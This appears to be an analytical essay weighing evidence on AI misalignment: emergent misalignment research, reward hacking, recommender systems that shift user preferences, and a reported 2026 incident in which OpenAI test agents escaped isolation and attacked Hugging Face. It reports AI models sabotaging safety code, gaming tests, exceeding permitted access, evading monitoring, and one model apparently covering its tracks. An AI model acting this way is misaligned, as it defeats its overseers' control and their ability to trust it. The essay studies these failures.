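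xAI's experiments can't decide between these explanations, even if they were done well. They show that Grok behaved badly with the lines and better without them, which makes the lines a cause. But millions of people have asked chatbots to be blunt and to match their tone, and the usual result is rudeness. The missing comparison is with other models. If several models from other companies had praised Hitler under the same instructions and in the same threads, the instructions would explain nearly everything. If only Grok had, its training would have to explain the difference.

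The GPT-4o case has the same ambiguity in reverse. OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to training, but a new system prompt reduced it substantially within hours. This doesn't show that an instruction caused the behaviour, because instructions can also suppress behaviour that comes from training.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Laboratory experiments can separate the effects of training from those of instructions, because the researchers control both. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI. When the team then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to someone who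 was only bored. Broad bad behaviour that follows training on a narrow kind is called emergent misalignment.

The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the team had picked for their interesting results, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The unmodified GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. A model trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did one trained on the same insecure code after the team rewrote the requests so that the user asked for it to teach a security class. The insecure code therefore can't have been the cause by itself. The two insecure-code datasets differed in what they implied about the assistant, which was helping a teacher in one and quietly sabotaging a customer in the other.

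In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked inside the model for an explanation. They reproduced the effect and extended it to models trained on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. They also produced the misalignment through reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers instead of giving it bad answers to copy.

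To see what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. They found ten features, out of 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest responded to quotations from morally dubious characters and to prompts that ask a chatbot to play a rule-breaking persona. Amplifying this "toxic persona" feature in the normal GPT-4o made it answer like a comic-book villain, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

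Their explanation is that a model learns many characters from the text it first trains on. Giving bad advice fits some of those characters better than it fits a helpful assistant, so training on bad advice strengthens those characters, including their other traits. Two papers support parts of this explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. Amplifying a single feature made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports extracting the persona from a model before any narrow training, which is better evidence that the persona already existed than finding it after that training would be.

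The persona account would also explain Grok's failure. A feature that activates on prompts asking for a rule-breaking character could also activate on instructions to offend and to match an extremist's tone. Nobody outside xAI has tested this on the model that failed.

Training a model on deliberately bad answers is artificial, since no company would do it. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) came closer to ordinary practice by studying reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit early with a code that means success. They then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were open to these cheats. At about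 the point when the model learned to cheat, its misalignment rose on every measure. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. After safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved in agent tasks.

Misalignment fell by 75 to 90% when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, although it kept cheating. Betley and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a model on insecure code that users had requested for a security class. In both experiments, training on an act that broke the rules led to general bad behaviour, but training on the same act mostly did not when someone had permitted it.

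Wang and colleagues had also trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, with a weaker result. The model became more deceptive and more willing to undermine oversight, but it scored zero on their main test of misalignment, which used chat questions and counted only malicious, illegal or unethical answers. The two companies' results may therefore differ partly because they measured different things and partly because Anthropic supplied documents about cheating.

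### How well the effect replicates

In the largest attempt to repeat Betley and colleagues' work, the effect was less general than it first seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, confirmed it in GPT-4o and tested 12 openly available models, scoring over a million answers. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can make a model a little worse. Only two of the 12 became clearly more misaligned in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Three more did so in only one run.

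The models also usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the coding skill. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the effect comes from training for too long and can be avoided. But in their medical experiment, training on reckless advice made all 12 models misaligned, and stopping early never prevented this without losing more than a tenth of what the model had learned. Some of this misalignment may be what the training directly taught, not a side effect, because medical advice is close to the benchmark's questions about harm and safety. Early stopping also works only if the developer measures the right behaviour during training, and OpenAI did not measure sycophancy in its release tests in April 2025.

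Other critics question how researchers measure the effect. *Position* (2026) describes training models on two sets of harmless but odd preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological. By the usual scoring, 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers were misaligned, about as many as other researchers had found after training on malicious code. Either almost any strange training disturbs a model's character a little, or the scoring counts some merely odd answers as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that the rate depends on the judge model, the cut-off score and the questions. Across eight models, it found no clear relation between size and misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein did find a correlation, but it depends mostly on a few very large models.

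Wang and colleagues at OpenAI restored their misaligned GPT-4o with only about 120 examples of good code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similarly fast recovery in a much smaller model, but their good answers were much longer than their bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. They tested one model and mainly one kind of advice, so this doesn't overturn OpenAI's result, but it is a reason not to assume that brief training on good examples will always repair a model.

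The 2026 work does not overturn the basic finding for GPT-4o and some other large models, but the reported rates are not very reliable, even to the nearest ten percentage points. None of it shows that emergent misalignment caused the flattery after the April update or the Grok posts. OpenAI gives a simpler explanation for the flattery, which is that the reward directly favoured agreeable answers.

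### Unpredictable training or careless release

Advocates can point out that the effects of training have repeatedly surprised researchers. Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, said that researchers the team surveyed before publication found the results highly surprising. Wang and colleagues discovered that an internal version of GPT-4o, trained to answer every request, recommended suicide to users who had not raised it, which OpenAI had not known. If developers can't foresee how a change in training will affect the way a chatbot talks to users, they have little reason to be confident about how it will behave in situations they can't test. Going back to an earlier version helps only when somebody notices the fault. Users noticed flattery within days because they could see it in the chatbot's replies, but an agent that sabotages safety code in one attempt out of eight might go unnoticed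 for much longer.

Skeptics have the better account of the April 2025 GPT-4o update. Researchers had described sycophancy by 2023, and OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o itself. The company built no release test for it, added a signal that rewards pleasing people, overrode its testers and launched because users liked the result. By xAI's account, its case involved forgotten code and instructions to be engaging. A company that wants more engagement, as critics say social media companies do, has a motive not to look closely for problems in a chatbot that people enjoy. On this reading, the cases are evidence about companies more than about whether models will develop dangerous aims. They raise P(not stopped), because a developer that ignores its testers over flattery may ignore them over something worse.

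Both readings predict bad updates, so another one would do little to show which is right. Forecasts would be a better test. Before each training run, a developer could write down how it expects a few dozen behaviours to change, then publish the comparison afterwards. If the forecasts were usually right and the company released the model anyway, the fault would lie in its choices. If they were often wrong even at careful companies, training would be unpredictable in the sense that worries advocates. Some early results suggest that forecasting is possible. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity before narrow training could predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature strengthen when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while their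 tests still showed no misalignment. Both methods depend on knowing which questions to ask or which feature to watch.

OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy before each release provides another check. If flattery goes away but new faults keep surprising the company, poor testing was not the whole problem. Plaintiffs in the lawsuits may also obtain internal messages, which could provide evidence that no experiment can. A message showing that staff had measured the harm and kept the feature because it held users' attention would strongly support the skeptics, while records of a serious search that found nothing would support the advocates.

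A short experiment would answer the Grok question. xAI has the old instructions and presumably still has the model. It could run the model with those instructions on the threads from 8 July, then let outside researchers try the same instructions on other companies' models.

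## Recommender systems as a possible existing case of misalignment

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees. Social media companies trained these systems on signs of users' approval long before chatbots learned to flatter people. Many platforms build theirs to predict engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time, and show people whatever scores highest. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that these systems have already learned behavior nobody wanted, with consequences for whole democracies. If he is right, recommender systems are a case of misalignment that has been causing harm for years.

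### Russell's claim

Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the solution for a system that maximizes clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to find out what each user likes and supply it. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the system gains by making users more extreme. He says the results include the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage at length.

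The passage combines three claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | What it says | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | The system maximizes something other than what users want | Users say they don't want the items it picks |
| Harm | Maximizing it leaves people or society worse off | Changing the feed changes people's feelings, opinions or health |
| Manipulation | The system learns to change users because changed users bring more clicks | The system gives up clicks now to make users easier to please later |

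Mismatch and harm can both occur without manipulation. A sweet shop may sell people sweets that they regret eating and that damage their teeth, without trying to change their tastes. Of the three, manipulation would be closest to what people fear from advanced AI, because the system would have found a harmful method by itself.

The forum questioner accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would manipulate users but doubted that current ones do. The questioner argued that making people more predictable is hard and would probably bring only a tiny gain compared with showing them what they already like. The questioner also distinguished changing what people want from telling them about something new, such as a YouTube channel whose later videos they then watch.

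### When changing the user pays

The argument depends on how far ahead a system looks. Let u₁ stand for a user's tastes at the start, u₂ for the same user's tastes one step later, and so on, and let x₁, x₂ and so on be the items the system shows. Engagement at each step, r, depends on both. Over T steps the system maximizes the expected total:

expected engagement = E[r(u₁, x₁) + r(u₂, x₂) + … + r(u_T, x_T)]

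The user's welfare is a different function, W(x₁, …, x_T), which is not used in training. Each item may also change the user's tastes, so u₂ can depend on x₁. A planner takes this into account, because the first item affects every later term in the sum, whereas a one-step predictor just picks the item the user is most likely to click on now.

Suppose a man clicks on half the woodworking videos he is shown. At first he clicks on only 30% of videos in which woodworkers insult each other, but each one he is shown raises that rate by 10 percentage points, up to 90%.

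| Number of videos shown | Expected clicks, woodworking only | Expected clicks, insults only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.9 |

The one-step predictor shows him woodworking every time. A planner that looks ten videos ahead shows him insults, which get fewer clicks on the first two videos but more clicks in total. If he would, on reflection, rate each woodworking video +1 and each insult −1, his welfare over the ten videos is +10 with the predictor and −10 with the planner.

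The same invented figures could describe a man who comes to love string quartets and is glad he did. A system that looks ahead has an incentive to change people, but the change need not be bad for them. A one-step predictor can also change people. If the insults had started at 55%, it would have shown them from the beginning, and the first man's taste for them would have grown as a side effect.

### Evidence from simulations

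Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish having an incentive from acting on it. A recommender system has an incentive to change its users whenever doing so would improve its score. The incentive stays hidden if the training method never lets the system benefit from the change, but a new training method can reveal it even if the scoring method stays the same.

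Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple task. A program had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so its best guess for both was zero. But if it guessed above 0.5 for one of them, the other became less variable in the next round and therefore easier to predict. Ordinary learners almost never exploited this. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often made less accurate guesses that made the next round easier. Each learner was still trained only on its current error, but selection favoured those whose guesses happened to make their own task easier.

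In another test, a program that was supposed to care only about its immediate reward could give up half a point in one round to gain a full point in the next. Population-based training again led programs to make this sacrifice, but one standard learning method also did so without it, in three of five runs. Designing a system to be short-sighted therefore does not guarantee that it will behave that way.

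The third experiment simulated a news site. Recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner, and they changed the simulated readers' interests faster and further. They also changed who used the site, since readers who disliked the top story became less likely to return. Evidence for Russell's claim has to rule out this effect, because an audience can become more predictable simply by losing its less predictable members. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with over 60% accuracy, which suggests that less accurate ones could not exploit the incentive.

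Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that showing a story always increased interest in its topic. It therefore can't show that real readers' interests change this way, only that, if they do, the training method affects how much a system exploits the change. As a remedy, they moved learners between copies of the environment so that none would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

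Social media companies do something similar to population-based training when they test versions of a ranking algorithm on live users and keep the one that brings people back most. Even if every version predicts only the next click, the company might select versions that happen to change users in profitable ways. This makes the claim that recommender systems manipulate users harder to dismiss than it would be if manipulation required deliberate long-term planning.

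In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used simulations to compare a one-step recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over many steps. They scored the recommended items by users' initial tastes and by the tastes users would have developed under random recommendations. They also trained a third recommender that was penalized when its choices did badly on those two scores.

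| Recommender | Engagement | Value by users' original tastes | Value by tastes formed on random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender gained 31% more engagement than the one-step version by steering nearly everyone towards the same tastes. Judged by their original tastes, users got nothing of value from what they chose. The one-step recommender pushed them in the same direction, but less. Carroll and colleagues describe the engagement lost to the penalty as slight, but it was about 30% of what the long-term recommender achieved, which would be a substantial loss for a company that sells advertising.

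These users were simulated too. The researchers borrowed an assumption from economics, that users' tastes drift towards whatever would be convenient given what they expect to see. They also gave some tastes an advantage by making the users who held them choose less randomly, and they picked a set-up in which a long-term system would act on its incentive to manipulate. They say that nobody has yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice. Russell co-wrote the paper, so by 2022 he had endorsed a much more cautious claim than the one in his book.

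Real recommenders differ in whether they look ahead, and outsiders can't easily tell which ones do. Carroll and colleagues write that most have been one-step systems, but that companies including YouTube and Meta have worked on long-term ones. Someone who replied to the forum question pointed out that Facebook had experimented with reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications, though it was unclear whether the system needed to plan ahead.

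### Experiments on real feeds

The mismatch claim has been tested most directly. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The participants then rated all of these tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from. The algorithm estimated how likely a user was to engage with a tweet in each of ten ways, such as replying or staying on it for two minutes.

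People wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary), but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. Those political tweets were considerably angrier, and the algorithm's selection left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Twitter had found in its own tests that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Engagement therefore matched what users wanted reasonably well overall but poorly for political tweets. These differences are small and were measured at one time, in a group that was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

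When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by users' stated wishes, anger and partisanship fell, but mostly because tweets from the other side disappeared, along with hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents remained about as common. A system that gave users what they asked for would be less misaligned with them but might still be bad for a democracy.

The largest experiment on harm found little evidence of it. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give some users a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part between October and December, according to Princeton's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy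 material on both, and less uncivil material on Facebook. But according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), their political polarization, knowledge of the news and participation in politics did not change significantly.

Michael Wagner, the academic who monitored the collaboration, called the work rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the work's independence. The experiment was also limited because people on a chronological feed still saw posts by friends whose own feeds the algorithm had shaped, and three months may be too short to undo the effects of years of exposure.

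A later study suggests why switching the algorithm off had so little effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, without the company's cooperation. Because X let people choose their feed, some participants were already using the chronological one, and the researchers could measure the effect of introducing the algorithm to them.

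Among those people, the algorithm increased engagement and moved opinions to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans care about, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. People who switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed showed no comparable change. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news media. It also led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they switched the algorithm off. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change in either direction.

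This is good evidence that a feed can change people in ways that last after they stop using it. However, only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, and people who reject a platform's default setting may differ from other users. Several of the effects could also be smaller than one percentage point.

Hostility between parties did change when researchers targeted it directly. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic views. Participants used X normally for three days. For the next week, the extension moved such posts down for some participants and added more of them for others, while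 the rest kept their usual feeds for comparison.

Participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than the comparison group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The three-year comparison makes a small number sound large, and the experiment doesn't show whether the change lasted. Participants also reported effects on anger and sadness while scrolling, but these no longer showed in the survey afterwards.

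These experiments provide evidence of a small mismatch and some harm, but none tested for manipulation. Gauthier and colleagues observed lasting changes, but an algorithm that only predicts clicks could cause them by repeatedly showing people posts that similar users tend to click on. To test Russell's claim, a company would have to compare, on real users, a recommender that optimizes for long-term clicks with one that optimizes only for the next click. It could check whether the long-term version passes over posts that users are more likely to click on, then give both groups of users the same random feed for a week and measure whose choices were easier to predict. Companies with the data to do this have little reason to publish the results.

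### The trials over addictive design

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for the depression and anxiety of Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and that Meta must pay 70% of the total. This was the first jury to treat social media apps as defective products. Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial.

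Kaley's lawyers focused on the design of the apps rather than on any particular post. The jury concluded that the companies had been negligent, had known their designs were dangerous and had failed to warn users (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*). Meta said that no single app can explain a teenager's mental health, and Google said that YouTube is a streaming service, not a social media site. Both said they would appeal. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, 2026, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*).

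The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. That case was about failing to protect children from sexual predators, so it has little bearing on recommender systems.

The Los Angeles verdict legally supports the harm claim, but only for one person. More than 1,500 similar cases were pending at the time, and their plaintiffs will have to prove their own injuries. It is also hard to know how much of the harm came from recommendations. The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) lists recommendation algorithms among the disputed features, along with autoplay and constant notifications. The last two don't require machine learning.

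The trial evidence weakens the case for misalignment in one respect. Kaley's lawyers showed the jury a Meta document that said "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." The better the plaintiffs prove that executives meant to hook children, the less it looks as if the software went against its makers' intentions.

### Whether the companies got what they chose

Skeptics can argue that a recommender that keeps a teenager scrolling is working as its owner intended, like a slot machine that keeps a gambler playing until morning. The company chose engagement as the objective, measured it, profited from it and kept the system running. On this view, the conflict is between a company and its customers, which is an old problem with familiar remedies such as lawsuits, regulation and competition.

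This objection is strong against the mismatch claim. If misalignment means pursuing aims that neither developers nor users intended, a system that maximizes engagement for a company that wants engagement isn't misaligned, even if its users dislike the results.

Company greed is a less convincing explanation of the means. Companies asked for clicks, but no one has shown that they asked for angry political posts. Krueger and colleagues argue that a performance measure specifies only the ends, so the choice of learning method helps decide which means a system uses. Piccardi and colleagues found that reducing hostile posts had no significant effect on how much people used X, reposted or liked. If a larger study confirmed this, the hostility would be harming users without making the company money, and greed would explain it badly. X's present owner may also not have chosen its political tilt.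 Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company.

A company's intentions can also change as it learns. In January 2018 Facebook altered its feed to favour "meaningful social interactions", meaning posts that would get friends and family talking. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported, from leaked documents, that Facebook's own researchers had warned that the change was rewarding outrage, and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had resisted some of the proposed fixes because he worried that they would reduce engagement. Leaked warnings are better evidence of what a company knew than a randomized experiment would be, though they are weaker evidence of harm. If the report is right, rewarding outrage began as an unintended result of a well-meant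 objective, which is close to misalignment, and became a business decision once managers understood the problem and left it in place.

Manipulation would be the hardest case for the skeptics to explain. If a recommender had learned to make people more extreme because extreme people are easier to predict, and no engineer had known, the company would not have chosen that method. The behavior would fit the definition of misalignment even if the company had chosen the goal of more clicks. But manipulation is also the claim for which the only evidence comes from simulations.

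### How far the analogy reaches

Russell uses recommenders as a small example of a general problem. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) describes his view that people can't write down every goal and exception that matters to them, so a machine that optimizes what they did write down will be misaligned. The feed experiments modestly support this view, since engagement didn't capture something Twitter's users cared about. But they should hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger from advanced AI, because a measure that a company can count will usually differ from what is good for people whether or not more capable systems would become dangerous.

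Russell also predicts that machines pursuing a fixed goal will try to stop people from switching them off. Recommenders provide no evidence for this. Meta turned off its ranking for thousands of people in 2020, and the software did nothing to prevent it. The obstacle to turning it off permanently is commercial, because people use the platforms less without it. A recommender can also only choose among things that other people have made. It could not write a message designed for one person's weaknesses, open an account or copy itself elsewhere, as an autonomous agent might.

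In the experiment on X, switching off the algorithm didn't reverse its effects, because people kept following the accounts it had led them to. The same difficulty would apply to more capable systems. The estimate of P(not stopped) assumes that stopping a system prevents the harm, but if the harm is a change in people, stopping the system prevents only further harm. The system may also have changed the people who must decide whether to stop it.

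Krueger and colleagues warned in 2020 that any system trained on human feedback could improve its score by making people easier to satisfy. Chatbots are now trained this way, and unlike a feed, they write their own material. OpenAI promised to remedy ChatGPT's flattery by giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, but this could make the problem worse. In the woodworking example, looking further ahead made it worthwhile to change the man's tastes. A chatbot trained to keep people satisfied for months would have an incentive to make them easier to satisfy, unless its developer also checked what they were like before.

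## The argument that people, not machine goals, cause AI harms

Skeptics who say a harmful social media feed works as the company chose make a similar argument about AI agents. After the Hugging Face attack, many computer scientists and security specialists objected to headlines about "rogue" AI and said people had caused the harm. They made at least four different claims. Some said an AI system has no intentions, and others said the agents did what OpenAI had told them to do. Some blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering, and some thought talk of rogue machines helps the company escape that blame. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest, and each has different implications for misalignment.

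### The claim that AI systems have no intentions

In August 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a popular retelling of the attack, in which agents founded "civilizations", became giddy with excitement and died trying to break out. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reprints a rebuttal by Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness. Seth wrote that agents don't feel, want or experience anything, and follow their code as water runs downhill. He thought that pretending otherwise distracts people from OpenAI's lax isolation of the test, makes them misunderstand why the agents acted, and encourages calls for AI rights. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) makes a similar comparison with viruses, which attack the body in complex, coordinated ways without feeling anything.

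Both comparisons are fair, but neither is reassuring, because floods and viruses kill people without having any intentions. An AI system can likewise be misaligned without feeling anything. Casey Newton, a technology journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, argues in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* that a company whose servers are under attack won't care whether the attacker is sentient.

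Seth's image of water also leaves out how agents come to act as they do. No programmer wrote code telling them to attack Hugging Face. Ann Dooms, who also dislikes the talk of civilizations, points to reinforcement learning in an article for VUB, a university in Brussels. She says the agents had no malicious intentions, but that an inadequate system for scoring and detecting their actions let harmful ones improve the score unnoticed. She is describing one way misalignment arises.

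Seth's objection is stronger against predictions that assume AI systems have human motives. In Patel's account, the agents that ended their own runs to help others look like martyrs, but many had already reasoned that they were unlikely to pass. Nothing that happened in July supports the idea that AI systems will rebel because a person in their position would resent it. Anyone who expects rebellion for that reason should lower their estimate of P(attempts it), the chance that a capable system tries to do harm. Someone who based their estimate on what training rewards has no reason to change it.

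### The claim that the agents did what they were told

In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word "rogue". "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said. Bode's *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired* quotes Oli Buckley of Loughborough University, who said that the models received an objective and pursued it "further than their operators anticipated", which he considers fundamentally different from deciding to rebel. OpenAI's instructions give this view some support. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that the company had prompted the model to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", so it did want the model to act like a hacker.

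The blogger Scott Alexander accepts much of this in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, which he wrote before OpenAI published its full report. He lists the mitigating factors, including the missing safeguards and the nature of the test. But he replies that people always expected a misaligned system to go wrong by doing what it was told. In the best-known thought experiment, someone tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns the world into paperclips. Buckley's phrase about going further than the operators anticipated would also describe that AI.

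Alexander also explains why many people had stopped taking the paperclip story seriously. Early chatbots learned mainly to predict text, so critics argued that they only imitate people and have no goals. He thinks this only delayed the problem. Companies wanted agents that complete long tasks, and rewarding a model for success teaches it to pursue success and to repeat whatever worked before. He gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which used a calculator to add 1 and 1 during about 5% of unrelated queries, apparently because training had somehow rewarded using the calculator.

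None of this shows that such behaviour would grow into a catastrophe, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that it would. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change society in the way earlier technologies did and that people can keep control of it. Much like Alexander, they define misalignment as a system working as designed or commanded when the design or command failed to capture what the person meant.

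Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with Nick Bostrom about what would happen if an AI took its commands too literally. If someone asks a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal them, they argue that its owners will shut it down and redesign it. Organizations give a system important work only after it has done less important work reliably, so a system with this flaw would never be put in control of anything vital.

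Narayanan and Kapoor therefore call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Unless someone intervened, whether it would hit was already determined, and the 2% reflected only how little the astronomers had measured. A forecast of nuclear war is different, because more observation would not remove most of the uncertainty.

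The Hugging Face attack gives the robot argument mixed support. The behaviour appeared in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, and the company shut the model down, but not quickly. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from OpenAI's disclosures. On 26 May an OpenAI team saw an agent posting on a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. OpenAI shut down the research models on 23 July, and found a last copy still running on 29 July, 64 days after the first sign. The robot argument depends on organizations stopping when they see small violations, but OpenAI had continued.

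The agents' instructions didn't permit the attack, so they aren't evidence against misalignment. OpenAI's test treated a flag obtained by any unintended route as a failure. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, told Scientific American that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task.

Alexander adds a case from Anthropic, in which Claude Mythos came across the answers to a test it was taking. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into words indicated that the model was working out how to cover its tracks. This is a single case, and the tool may mistranslate, so it can't show how often this happens. If the translation was right, though, misunderstanding the rules is not the only reason models overstep.

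### The claim that OpenAI neglected basic engineering

Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, now works at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of the AI industry. She says that OpenAI sidelined "very basic engineering practices" that could have perfectly prevented the attack. There is good evidence for most of this. A ZDNET article reposted on SoylentNews quotes Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped develop ExploitGym. Her team designed the test to run in isolation, with gateways that restrict which outside services an agent can reach, but companies may substitute their own arrangements. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American that he was surprised when OpenAI announced, after the attack, that it had begun monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of judging each step alone. He thinks such monitoring should be standard.

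"Perfectly" is still too strong. The agents reached the internet through a flaw in a software-download service, which Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026) describes as previously unknown. A careful company can have unknown flaws too, but it would also have further barriers behind the first one and staff who act on alarms. Neglect therefore explains the attack's duration and extent better than it explains the first escape.

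Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in September 2026 with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They distinguish alignment, which changes the system itself to make it less likely to do harm, from control, which means safeguards outside the system. They say known control methods would have prevented the attack, and they treat it primarily as a security problem.

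They disagree with security specialists who think that methods from thirty years ago are enough, because controls have to improve as agents do. But they expect extra investment in control to achieve more than the same investment in alignment. They also concede that in their 2025 essay they gave too little attention to accidents during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

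This concession weakens the reassuring part of the engineering claim, which depends on companies taking those precautions. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to become far more dangerous, disputes the more basic idea that control is enough without alignment. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group's reply to the 2025 essay, lists that idea among six theses it rejects. Neither side's argument requires defending OpenAI's precautions. In Platformer, Newton wrote that AI companies can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them, and that the attack demonstrated both the responsibility and the lack of control.

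### The word "rogue" and who benefits from it

People in this dispute use "rogue" in at least three ways. Woodward and Buckley reserve it for a machine that turns against people, which the agents did not do. Hobbhahn accepts it for behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, and in that sense the agents were rogue. Samuel Hammond, whom Alexander cites, applies it to an AI that has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control. The agents did not meet that definition, because they were still running on OpenAI's machines when people stopped them. Much of the dispute is about what the word means, and the rest is mostly about who is to blame.

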